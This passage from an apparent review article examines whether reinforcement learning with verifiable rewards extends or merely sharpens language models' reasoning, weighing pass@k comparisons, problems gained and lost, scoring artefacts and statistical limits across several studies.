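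This works only when the errors are concentrated in a few texts. If they are spread over an enormous number of texts, removing 8 changes almost nothing. A real network would also lower the probability of similar texts, which could make penalties more effective, but none of these theorems guarantees that the freed probability goes to correct answers. One encouraging result comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks by updating only on problems with no success in 8 rollouts.

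### Partial credit

Partial credit gives training a signal before the model gets a complete answer right. If a verifier can check the answer after every token, the model can find the first correct token, then the second, and so on. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the worst-case amount of training then grows with N × k instead of k^N, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the vocabulary size. For 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, N × k is 4,096. In their synthetic experiment, the same four clusters improved once the model received rewards for correct partial answers.

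Foster and colleagues obtain a related result for algorithms that can resume generation from any partial answer. They also assume that a model of the same kind can write the best answers token by token. The computation needed then depends on how well the base model covers each token rather than each whole answer. For the six-step solution, this is roughly the difference between searching six times for something with probability 0.1 and searching once for something with probability one in a million.

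Both results require reliable feedback on partial answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume a perfect check of every partial answer. Few real tasks provide such a check, and staged rewards built for particular tasks only approximate it.

Partial credit can also lead training astray. Huang, Jiang and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which GRPO descends. In the table model, each answer has its own score, and REINFORCE changes the score by

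step size × probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

The middle factor favours answers that are already common. Suppose the fully correct answer has probability 5% and reward 1, a nearly correct one has probability 65% and reward 0.9, and a wrong one has probability 30% and reward 0. One step of size 1 raises the average reward from 0.64 to 0.70, but the fully correct answer falls from 5% to about 4.8% because the nearly correct one gains much more. Exact reweighting by e raised to the reward would instead raise the fully correct answer to 6.7%.

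Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this effect can become extreme. In their example, the best answers start with a combined probability of at least one in six, then become exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate score for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters cause the failure. A KL penalty that ties the model to the base model does not prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow large improvements also allows the collapse. The problem cannot arise with a right-or-wrong reward on a single prompt, because the average reward is then the probability of success.

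Their remedy is to measure the KL penalty from the most recent model and reset that reference periodically, so that each stage can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. If training solves each stage accurately enough, then on most prompts the model always produces the best answers at least half as often as the base model did. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of GRPO are accurate enough for linear softmax models, and that the amount of training needed depends on the base model's coverage. The theorem therefore shows that training can efficiently amplify answers these base models could already reach, but it does not cover large networks. Training for ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, also reset the reference, and Wu and colleagues found that the model still lost access to more problems than it gained.

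## Pass@k comparisons of base and self-trained models

In the table model, training with a verifier can only add to the problems a model reaches, but in a network with shared parameters it may add many more or remove some, so the theory does not settle what real training runs do. Researchers test this by drawing hundreds or thousands of answers from a model before and after training and comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained model's lead over the base model should vanish as k grows if training only helps it find answers it could already give, but part of the lead should remain if training brings new problems within reach.

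### Curves that cross

Later work keeps returning to a comparison that Yue and colleagues published in April 2025 and revised that November. They mostly used models that other groups had released. For mathematics, they compared four models (the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO. That training used school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), and rewarded only correct final answers. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models with high scores on difficult competition problems. DAPO-32B is named after its training algorithm, a variant of GRPO. The hardest test was AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

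Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers sampled with a nucleus threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, which divides every token's score by 0.6 before the softmax and so shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. They drew 128 answers per problem on the larger tests and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23, two small contest sets.

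The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME24, Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B led their base models by up to nearly 30 points at small k, but they also fell behind as k increased.

The curves looked much the same for programming and for geometry problems with diagrams. The programming models were Coder-R1, trained on 12,000 coding problems, and DeepCoder-14B. RLVR tends to be unstable when applied directly to a base model in these two fields, so the starting models had already been through instruction tuning or distillation. The comparisons therefore measure what RLVR added after that training.

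### Lucky answers

A program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by accident, but a wrong mathematical argument can end in the right number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct one. A base model might therefore lead at large k merely because its guesses are more varied.

To check whether correct answers came from luck, Yue and colleagues read solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck matters most. The base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems. The base model reached the correct answer with sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model did so on 23. On the geometry tests, each model had a sound solution to 7 of 8 hard problems.

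For AIME24, they first removed the problems that the 7B base model occasionally answered correctly without written reasoning. The pass@k curves still crossed on the remaining 18 of 30 problems. Among the hardest of these, the base model had sound solutions to 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous seventh, and the trained model had sound solutions to 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they show no sign that lucky guesses helped the base model more.

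### Questions gained and lost

Two models can have the same pass@k score while solving different problems, so Yue and colleagues listed which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Coder-R1's starting model solved 23, and Coder-R1 solved 19 of those and one other.

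Wu and colleagues did this count on a larger scale in the October 2026 version of their paper. They classified each question as expansion, shrinkage, preservation (both models solve it) or solved by neither. For most models, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 to each question in science, programming, logic and factual recall. They drew 256 answers per question from OLMo-2-1B.

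| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B (questions with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

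Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of this turnover is sampling luck, because a question that a model rarely solves may be solved in one batch of samples and not in the next. Luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 questions and lost 175, which is far too lopsided for luck to explain, so it lost access to some questions. Phi4-Reason-Plus gained 16 and lost 23, and luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The evidence that the set of solvable questions shrank is strong for ProRL and Skywork, moderate for the AceReason models and weak for the rest.

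The totals also depend on how many questions were available to gain or lose. ProRL's starting model had solved 2,563 questions and missed 841. Version 2 lost 6.8% of the questions the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had missed, so the two rates are much closer than the counts. No gains were possible on AMC23 because the starting model already solved every question.

Many of the losses are in skills that ProRL's training did not target. Version 1 lost 26 questions and gained 3 on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, and lost 35 and gained 10 on SciBench, a set of university science problems.

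Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, call a question "realized" if the model's default procedure answers it correctly and "reachable" if at least one of K samples is correct. They compared DAPO-32B and a SimpleRL model with their base models on 300 questions each from the mathematics datasets GSM8K and DART-Math, using K = 200. In each of the four combinations of model and dataset, training corrected the default answer on between 11 and 68 questions, all of which the base model had already reached. Training also turned between 6 and 24 correct answers into wrong ones.

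On DART-Math, DAPO-32B's default accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.7%, while the share of questions it could solve within K samples fell from 96.0% to 82.7%. In a check on 150 questions, doubling K to 400 did not raise the trained model's share, so a shortage of samples doesn't explain the drop. The SimpleRL model's default accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.3%, while the share it could solve within K samples barely changed.

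The test could easily have missed expansion, however, because DAPO-32B's base model reached 288 of the 300 DART-Math questions, leaving only 12 that training could have added. The distribution of the gains is more informative. Training fixed 85% to 92% of the questions that the base model missed by default but answered correctly in more than 35% of samples, and generally a smaller share of those it rarely solved. Part of the gain came from prompt format. With the base model's prompt, the trained models fixed only 41% to 50% as many of these questions as they did with their own.

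Smaller replications found similar results. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of RLVR on 30 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts each. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The model solved 20 problems before training and 19 after, and the ten it had missed remained unsolved. Verma cancelled a longer run because of this result but cautioned that 30 problems give only a rough estimate. If training had given the model an independent 10% chance of solving each of those ten problems, it would still have missed all of them 35% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a larger drop for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 2025 AIME, from 20% to 10% at 256 attempts under ordinary RLVR.

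### Tasks where the gains held

The totals for ProRL leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles with their own checkers. ProRL was trained on these puzzles, so expansion is most likely to appear on them. Wu and colleagues tested the puzzles separately, with up to 16,384 samples per question.

On most of the plotted puzzles, ProRL was much more reliable than its starting model but solved no problems that the starting model couldn't solve with enough attempts. For example, it solved 96% of hard graph-colouring problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On three tasks, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested.

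| Task | Samples per question | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming a row of digits (arc_1d) | 64 | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Writing a structured list (boxnet) | 64 | 14.8% | 28.3% |
| | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Colouring a 20-vertex graph | 64 | 18.7% | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |

Boxnet gives the strongest evidence of expansion, because the gap between the self-trained and starting models was no smaller at 16,384 samples than at 64. On the graph-colouring task, the starting model was catching up quickly and might well have closed the gap with a few thousand more samples. The self-trained model's lead on arc_1d had also halved.

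Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for these gains. The first is that the tasks require several operations in one answer, such as choosing a colour for every vertex. The starting model may manage each operation some of the time but rarely all of them together, and rewarding the rare complete successes could make the whole sequence more reliable. The expansion view relies on this effect, in which the probabilities of the steps multiply. The second explanation is that the starting model often wrote answers in a format the checker rejected, and training may have taught it the expected one. The researchers rewrote the prompts and the answer extraction to accept more formats before they counted anything, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

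On three other puzzles, training shrank the range of questions the model could solve. On one about family relationships, ProRL solved 84% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 14% for the starting model. After 1,024 attempts, the starting model had solved all of them and ProRL had solved 88%.

### Whether the base model would write the same solutions

Solving the same problems does not mean using the same solutions. Yue and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For an answer of T tokens it is

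exp(−(1/T) × the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens)

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a value of 1 means that it predicted every token with certainty. The researchers picked two AIME24 problems at random, drew 16 answers to each from both the 7B base model and its trained version, and computed the perplexity of every answer under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range of the base model's own answers, so they resembled solutions that the base model tends to write.

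This is the basis for the claim that RLVR adds no new reasoning paths, but it is weak evidence. Two problems can't represent a benchmark, and perplexity averages over tokens, so a single unlikely step barely changes it. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.20 apart from one token, which introduces an essential idea and which the base model has only a one-in-a-million chance of writing at that point. That token raises the perplexity only to about 1.22, although the base model would almost never produce the solution.

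Wu and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how well ProRL and its starting model predicted solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions that ProRL had lost, it predicted these solutions less well than its starting model did. For Sonnet 4's solutions to the AIME24 questions, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On the questions that ProRL had gained in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38 for Sonnet 4's solutions. On AIME24 questions that neither model solved, it rose from 8.76 to 14.91, so training made already improbable solutions even less probable. The changes in the counts match changes in the probability of whole solutions, and are therefore less likely to be only sampling luck.

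### Six algorithms and longer training

The released models differ in training data, length and settings, so a poor training recipe could explain why some fell behind their base models. To address this, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms in the same software: GRPO, DAPO, the older PPO, RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, with 8 rollouts per problem at each step, and tested on another 821. Several of the algorithms differ from GRPO mainly in what they subtract from the reward. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, and ReMax subtracts the reward of the model's greedy answer.

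All six algorithms raised pass@1 on the test problems from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Pass@256 hardly changed, ending between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. If everything the base model solves in 256 attempts counts as available to training, pass@1 after training was still 41 to 45 points below that level. This weakens one practical objection to the sharpening view, since a method that only sharpens would still have much room to improve.

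The paper's summary that base models consistently overtake trained ones at large k also needs qualifying. At k = 256, Reinforce++ finished 0.5 or 0.6 points ahead of the base model on the training problems, the test problems and MATH500, a margin of about five questions on the 821-problem test. On MATH500, all six trained models were ahead, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These runs are better evidence that training did not expand the range of problems the model can solve than that it shrank that range.

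Shrinkage appeared with longer training. The table follows the GRPO run.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16.4 points, from 26.1% to 42.5%, but on the test problems it rose by only 3.2 points. Over the same period, pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4.4 points, more than twice the fall on the training problems. By then, the model was largely learning the 2,000 training problems at the expense of others. A larger or more varied set of problems might have delayed this, but the experiment didn't include one.

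Wu and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained a 1.5B model with DAPO and tested it every 30 steps. On OlympiadBench, the early model gained 13 questions and lost 22 compared with its starting point. By step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On the 2025 AIME, it was one question ahead of its starting point at some checkpoints but finished one behind.

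Yue and colleagues tried several remedies. Raising the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 helped slightly at large k, but the trained model still fell behind the base model, and limited computing power stopped that run after 220 steps. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but, surprisingly, made pass@128 much worse, although in theory the penalty protects the base model's range of answers. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its token choices were as varied as the base model's recovered only some of the loss, so reduced randomness does not fully explain it.

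Wu and colleagues offer a reason why temperature falls short. They measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of individual tokens and of the final answers in 32 samples. ProRL's token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training, while its answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model's wording became less predictable, but it reached the same answer more often, so extra randomness in wording does not necessarily produce a different approach to the problem.

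*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to borderline problems, where a model sometimes uses a correct approach and sometimes a wrong one. A small group of rollouts can miss the rare correct attempts, and training then settles on the wrong approach. On this account, sharpening helps on easy problems but can hurt on borderline ones, so a uniform penalty or temperature can't suit both.

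### Solutions from outside the model

Training on another model's solutions gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, the RLVR-trained Oat-Zero, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. A 7B network can therefore solve many more problems than this base model does, so network size does not explain why RLVR failed to extend the range of problems it could solve. The comparison does not show where DeepSeek-R1 got its methods. RLVR was also a large part of its training, but it started from a far stronger base model.

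For a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, DeepMath-103K, with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate solutions it did not write, while DAPO rewards the model's own attempts. The table gives pass@256 before and after training.

| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
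| AIME25 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC23 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| MATH500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning never reduced the total, and DAPO reduced it on four of the six tests. With a single attempt, though, DAPO was ahead on Minerva (40.8% to 36.0%) and MATH500 (85.0% to 78.2%). DAPO gained on the two AIME sets, but each has 30 questions, so the gains amount to one question on AIME24 and two on AIME25.

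Li and colleagues found the same contrast in a family of OLMo models, using 150 questions and 64 samples per question. The base model solved 74.0% of the questions at least once. A version trained only with RLVR on mathematics solved 60.7%, even though its default accuracy had risen from 12.7% to 25.3%. A version fine-tuned on written-out reasoning solved 82.0%, with a default accuracy of 62.0%.

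These results agree with the theory, since a supplied solution gives the model something to learn from even when all its own attempts fail. They also support one part of the argument for an imitation ceiling, because the models in these experiments learned to solve new problems mainly from solutions written by people or other models.

### Larger models, tools and sampling budgets

Most of these models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and outside groups could run only training recipes with published weights. In their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a more capable model that Mistral had trained purely with RLVR. They confined their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community and listed larger training runs, better exploration and tool use as possible ways past the limit. None of these experiments tested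 the much larger runs of the leading laboratories.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found an exception among models that can call tools while they work. In one category of tasks, the base model was slightly ahead on a single attempt, with 36.3% to the trained model's 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led by about 4 points at 64. The lead grew with k, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for mathematics, and the paper interprets this as trading reliability for the ability to solve a wider range of tasks. The result covers only one category and at most 64 attempts, so the base model may still catch up with more attempts.

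*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that a crossing point reflects how training has moved probability between prompts, not an absolute ceiling on what the base model can do. The interpretation of any single result also depends on the number of attempts allowed. On the dice puzzles in Reasoning Gym, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL solved every question within 32 attempts, while its starting model had solved 36% after 256 attempts and needed 8,192 to solve them all. A comparison at 256 attempts would therefore count 64% of the puzzles as expansion, and one at 8,192 would count none.

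## Disputes over what pass@k shows

Researchers who believe that RLVR does more than sharpen a model mostly accept that the pass@k curves cross in mathematics, but they dispute what the crossing means. Some argue that many of the base model's successes at large k are lucky guesses. Others argue that the average hides problems the trained model has newly learned to solve, or that mathematics is the wrong domain to test.

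### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between DAPO-32B and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. With ordinary scoring, the base model again caught up with DAPO-32B and overtook it. But when they examined how the base model had reached its answers, they found that some correct ones came from faulty reasoning. On a 2024 AIME problem about rhombuses drawn on a hyperbola, it assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point of the diagonals in the wrong place, but still reached the correct answer, 480. On a problem about a tetrahedron, it set up a faulty determinant, skipped the calculation and wrote the correct answer, 104.

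Their corrected measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), counts an attempt only if the final answer and the written reasoning are both correct. People can't read tens of thousands of solutions, so a second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, reviews the reasoning in each one three times. The researchers plot the results under a strict rule (all three reviews must pass the solution), a majority rule and a lenient rule (one pass is enough).

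The trained model led under this measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model can't have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended. Its lead was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could solve most of those problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Many Minerva questions are physics problems with free-form answers, while DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

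Yue and colleagues' manual checks had suggested the opposite, because the base model reasoned soundly on at least as many of the hardest AIME24 problems as the trained model. But they checked a 7B model on six problems, while Wen and colleagues tested a 32B model on all 30. Both results can be correct, and six problems are too few to rule out a sizeable effect on the full test.

When the judge wrongly rejects sound solutions, it lowers the base model's score more than the trained model's. Suppose that in 1,024 attempts at a problem, the base model writes one sound solution and the trained model writes 200. A judge that wrongly rejects a fifth of sound solutions would miss the base model's success 20% of the time and the trained model's almost never. The lenient rule would cut the 20% to 0.8% if the three reviews erred independently, but a judge may well repeat its mistake. Wen and colleagues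 found the same trends with two other judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. But all three judges used the same instructions, which list missing steps as an error, so each could reject a terse but valid solution. The gap on AIME is good evidence that ordinary pass@k overstates the ability of base models on tests with guessable answers, though the exact size of the gap is less certain.

Wen and colleagues prove that RLVR reduces lucky answers on average, even though the verifier checks only the final result, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 5% of the time. The average reward is then 0.135 and the standard deviation about 0.34. In a large GRPO group, sound attempts get an average weight of about +2.2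 and unsound ones about −0.25.

The theorem concerns averages, and an individual solution that reaches the right answer by luck still earns the full reward. When the researchers repeated DAPO's training, the final model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. But on the median question, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of those correct answers. Training could not reduce the other 30% or so, because a group in which every answer is correct gives the model no signal to learn from.

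Lucky answers are too rare in programming to explain the crossings Yue and colleagues found there. Wen and colleagues instead offer counterexamples from the same field. AceReason-Nemotron-7B outscored its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, at up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B did the same on the newest version, and its lead at large k came entirely from medium and hard problems. Both started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues counted more losses than gains for models from both families, but their totals combine several subjects, so a model may have gained in programming and lost elsewhere.

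In mathematics, RLVR gave the same distilled model no clear advantage at large k, even when the judge checked the reasoning. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned most of what RLVR could teach it through distillation. Whether RLVR enables a model to solve problems it previously could not therefore seems to depend on the training recipe, the subject and the starting model. Correcting for lucky answers resolves the question for only some combinations of these.

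### Where the model writes its answer

Scoring can also err in the opposite direction by missing the base model's correct answers. Evaluation software usually searches the output for an answer, often inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. A base model that writes "The correct answer is B" without the box may get no credit.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this matters for multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the subject of the models' RLVR training. He generated answers from released base models and their RLVR-trained versions, then scored the same text twice. He first used answer-reading programs copied from public code, then a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer either in the box or elsewhere in the text.

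On 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, one model's accuracy rose 30.6 points after training when graded by a program that reads only boxed answers, but 9.8 points when graded by a program that also reads answers outside the box. Across four 7B model pairs and three tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with the first program and 4.0 with the second, so formatting accounted for 82% of the gain measured by the first (95% interval, 77% to 87%). A separate estimate, made by having language models read a sample of the answers, was 77%. The base models had boxed 27% of the answers that the second program could find, and the trained models 58%.

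The share of the gain due to formatting varies a great deal with the model and the software. For the pair that Wen and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-32B, it was only 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%, because the base model already boxed its answers when the prompt asked it to. Four public programs run on the same ARC-Challenge answers gave gains of 30.6, 30.6, 1.0 and −1.8 points. Lyu wrote his own prompts and did not reproduce any published evaluation, so the 82% does not apply directly to published scores.

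He scored one answer per question, but the effect on pass@k follows from the formula. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly in 10% of attempts and puts 27% of those answers in the box. A program that reads only the box records a success rate of 2.7%, so at k = 1 the base model looks much worse than it is. At k = 256 it still scores 99.9%. A trained model that had only learned to use the box would therefore lead at small k and lose its lead at large k, which is the pattern expected from sharpening. Better formatting can look like expansion only where the base model almost never writes an answer in an accepted form.

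### What zero successes can establish

Even perfect scoring leaves a problem with the word "unsolved". A model that fails 256 times may succeed on the next attempt. Setting the probability of k failures in a row, (1 − p)^k, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest success rate that the failures leave plausible at the 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column of the table gives the chance that a group of 8 training rollouts would include a success if p were as high as the bound allows.

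| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on p | Chance of a success in 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% | 0.15% |

The bound shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero, so no number of failures proves that a model cannot solve a problem. It also applies to one problem at a time. If an evaluator gives a model 256 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, and the model's success rate on each is just under 1.2%, it will fail every attempt on about 50 problems. The evaluator would list those 50 as beyond the model, although they are no harder for it than the other 950.

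It is easier to show that training improved a model than to show that the base model could never have solved a problem. If the base model fails all 256 attempts at a problem and the trained model succeeds in 60% of its attempts, training has raised the success rate at least fiftyfold, at the 95% confidence level. That would be a large practical gain even if the base model would eventually have found a solution.

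### Gains hidden by losses

Yue and colleagues based much of their case on totals across problems, which can fall even while a model learns to solve some new ones. Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that tested Codex, argue that ordinary RLVR inevitably hides such gains. A small increase in p raises a problem's pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. For k = 256, this multiplier is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 12.5%. Raising p from zero to 0.1% adds 22.6 percentage points to the problem's pass@256, while raising it from 12.5% to 50% adds nothing measurable.

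RLVR commonly uses 8 rollouts per problem, so 1/8 is the lowest nonzero success rate training can observe. A problem solved once in 8 rollouts has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 1, which further training can hardly raise. The true success rate could be lower than 1/8, so Chen and colleagues treat every success rate as equally likely before the rollouts. On that assumption, the chance that 256 attempts would all fail after one success in 8 is still only about 0.1%.

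They call training on such problems "overtraining", and they tracked it in a standard RLVR run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems. The share of problems the model solved in at least 7 of 8 rollouts rose from 16% to 64% over 20 passes through the data. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

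The argument considers only the problem that the model is practising. On the expansion view, practice on half-solved problems is valuable because of what carries over to unsolved ones through shared parameters, which the formula leaves out. The researchers tested for this effect by training separate models, each on problems with the same number of successes in 8 rollouts (0, 1, 4 or 8). Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two difficult tests. Training on problems with more successes produced progressively larger declines on the harder tests. In this setting, practice on problems the model could already solve narrowed its answers more than it extended them.

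On three tests that the training had not used, the base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems and solved the other 711 at least once. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 at least once and failed all 256 attempts on 152 of the 711. Some of these changes are sampling luck. If a problem's success rate has not changed, each success is equally likely to come from the attempts before or after training, so five successes would all come from before training about 3% of the time.

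| Successes in the batch that solved the problem | Problems gained | Problems lost | Chance that exactly this many all fall in that batch, if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 38 | 152 | 50% |
| at least 2 | 17 | 91 | 25% |
| at least 5 | 3 | 32 | 3% |

Luck could explain the 3 gains but not the 32 losses. If training leaves a problem's success rate unchanged, the chance of no successes in one batch and five or more in the other is at most about 0.9%, whatever that rate is. Across 976 problems, luck should therefore produce at most about nine such gains and nine such losses.

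The gains looked stronger earlier in training. After two passes through the data, 70 of the 265 problems the base model had not solved had at least one success, and 134 had one at one or more of the six checkpoints. Chen and colleagues point out that 68 problems were solved at two or more checkpoints in a row, which a single lucky sample could not explain. But a problem with an unchanged success rate of 0.4% would fail all 256 of the base model's attempts 36% of the time, and would then be solved at least once at both of any two given checkpoints 41% of the time. The counts fit the claim that RLVR enables the model to solve some new problems while it loses the ability to solve others, but they are much better evidence for the losses.

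### Learning from failures alone

Standard GRPO provides no training signal from groups with no correct answers, so Chen and colleagues used a scheme that penalises each wrong answer directly. This moves probability to other answers, as in the table model.

This works partly because the model can already solve many of these problems some of the time. If it solves a problem in 5% of rollouts, a set of 8 rollouts will contain no success about 66% of the time, but a set of 256 will almost certainly contain one. A small shift in probability can also matter when the success rate is much lower. Suppose a correct answer has probability 0.5% and one mistaken approach takes up 80% of rollouts. If the penalty halves the probability of that approach to 40%, and all the other answers grow in proportion, the probability of the correct answer triples to 1.5%. Pass@1 rises by one point, while pass@256 rises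 from 72% to 98%.

The same arithmetic makes a higher pass@256 ambiguous. The model may have learned something about the problem, or it may just have stopped repeating one mistake and so spread its attempts more widely. The model learns very little from a failure about which of the remaining answers is right.

Bayesian Boundary Gating, a method based on this idea, weights each problem by how much an update is likely to raise its pass@k. With 8 rollouts, problems with no successes get about 67% of the weight, problems with one success get about 23%, and problems with four or more get none. The method also gives penalties for wrong answers more weight than rewards for right ones. The table compares the trained model with its base model.

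| Test | Problems | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@256, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 64.5% → 75.6% | 96.2% → 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 28.5% → 37.1% | 78.5% → 78.5% |
| Minerva | 272 | 24.4% → 37.1% | 80.9% → 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% |

The ten-point rise on AIME 2025 is the most striking result but the least reliable, because it reflects three more problems solved (19 instead of 16) in a single training run. Variants of a comparison method that stopped training early or skipped the easiest problems scored between 53.3% and 60.0% on the same test, so differences of one or two problems are common. Ordinary GRPO fell to 46.7%, or 14 problems.

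The three larger tests are more informative. In them, the method raised pass@1 by 9 to 13 points and kept pass@256 almost exactly at the base model's level, while the ordinary algorithms lowered pass@256. Shrinkage therefore looks like a consequence of how developers usually allocate training updates, and they can largely avoid it. But these tests did not show expansion, and the experiments cover only one training set and one 7B model.

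### Tasks that need several steps

All of these measurements treat an attempt as a single piece of text. A model that uses tools, such as a search engine, can also vary how many times it uses them in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first find out who the director is and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts will not help unless it already knows or guesses the director's name or nationality.

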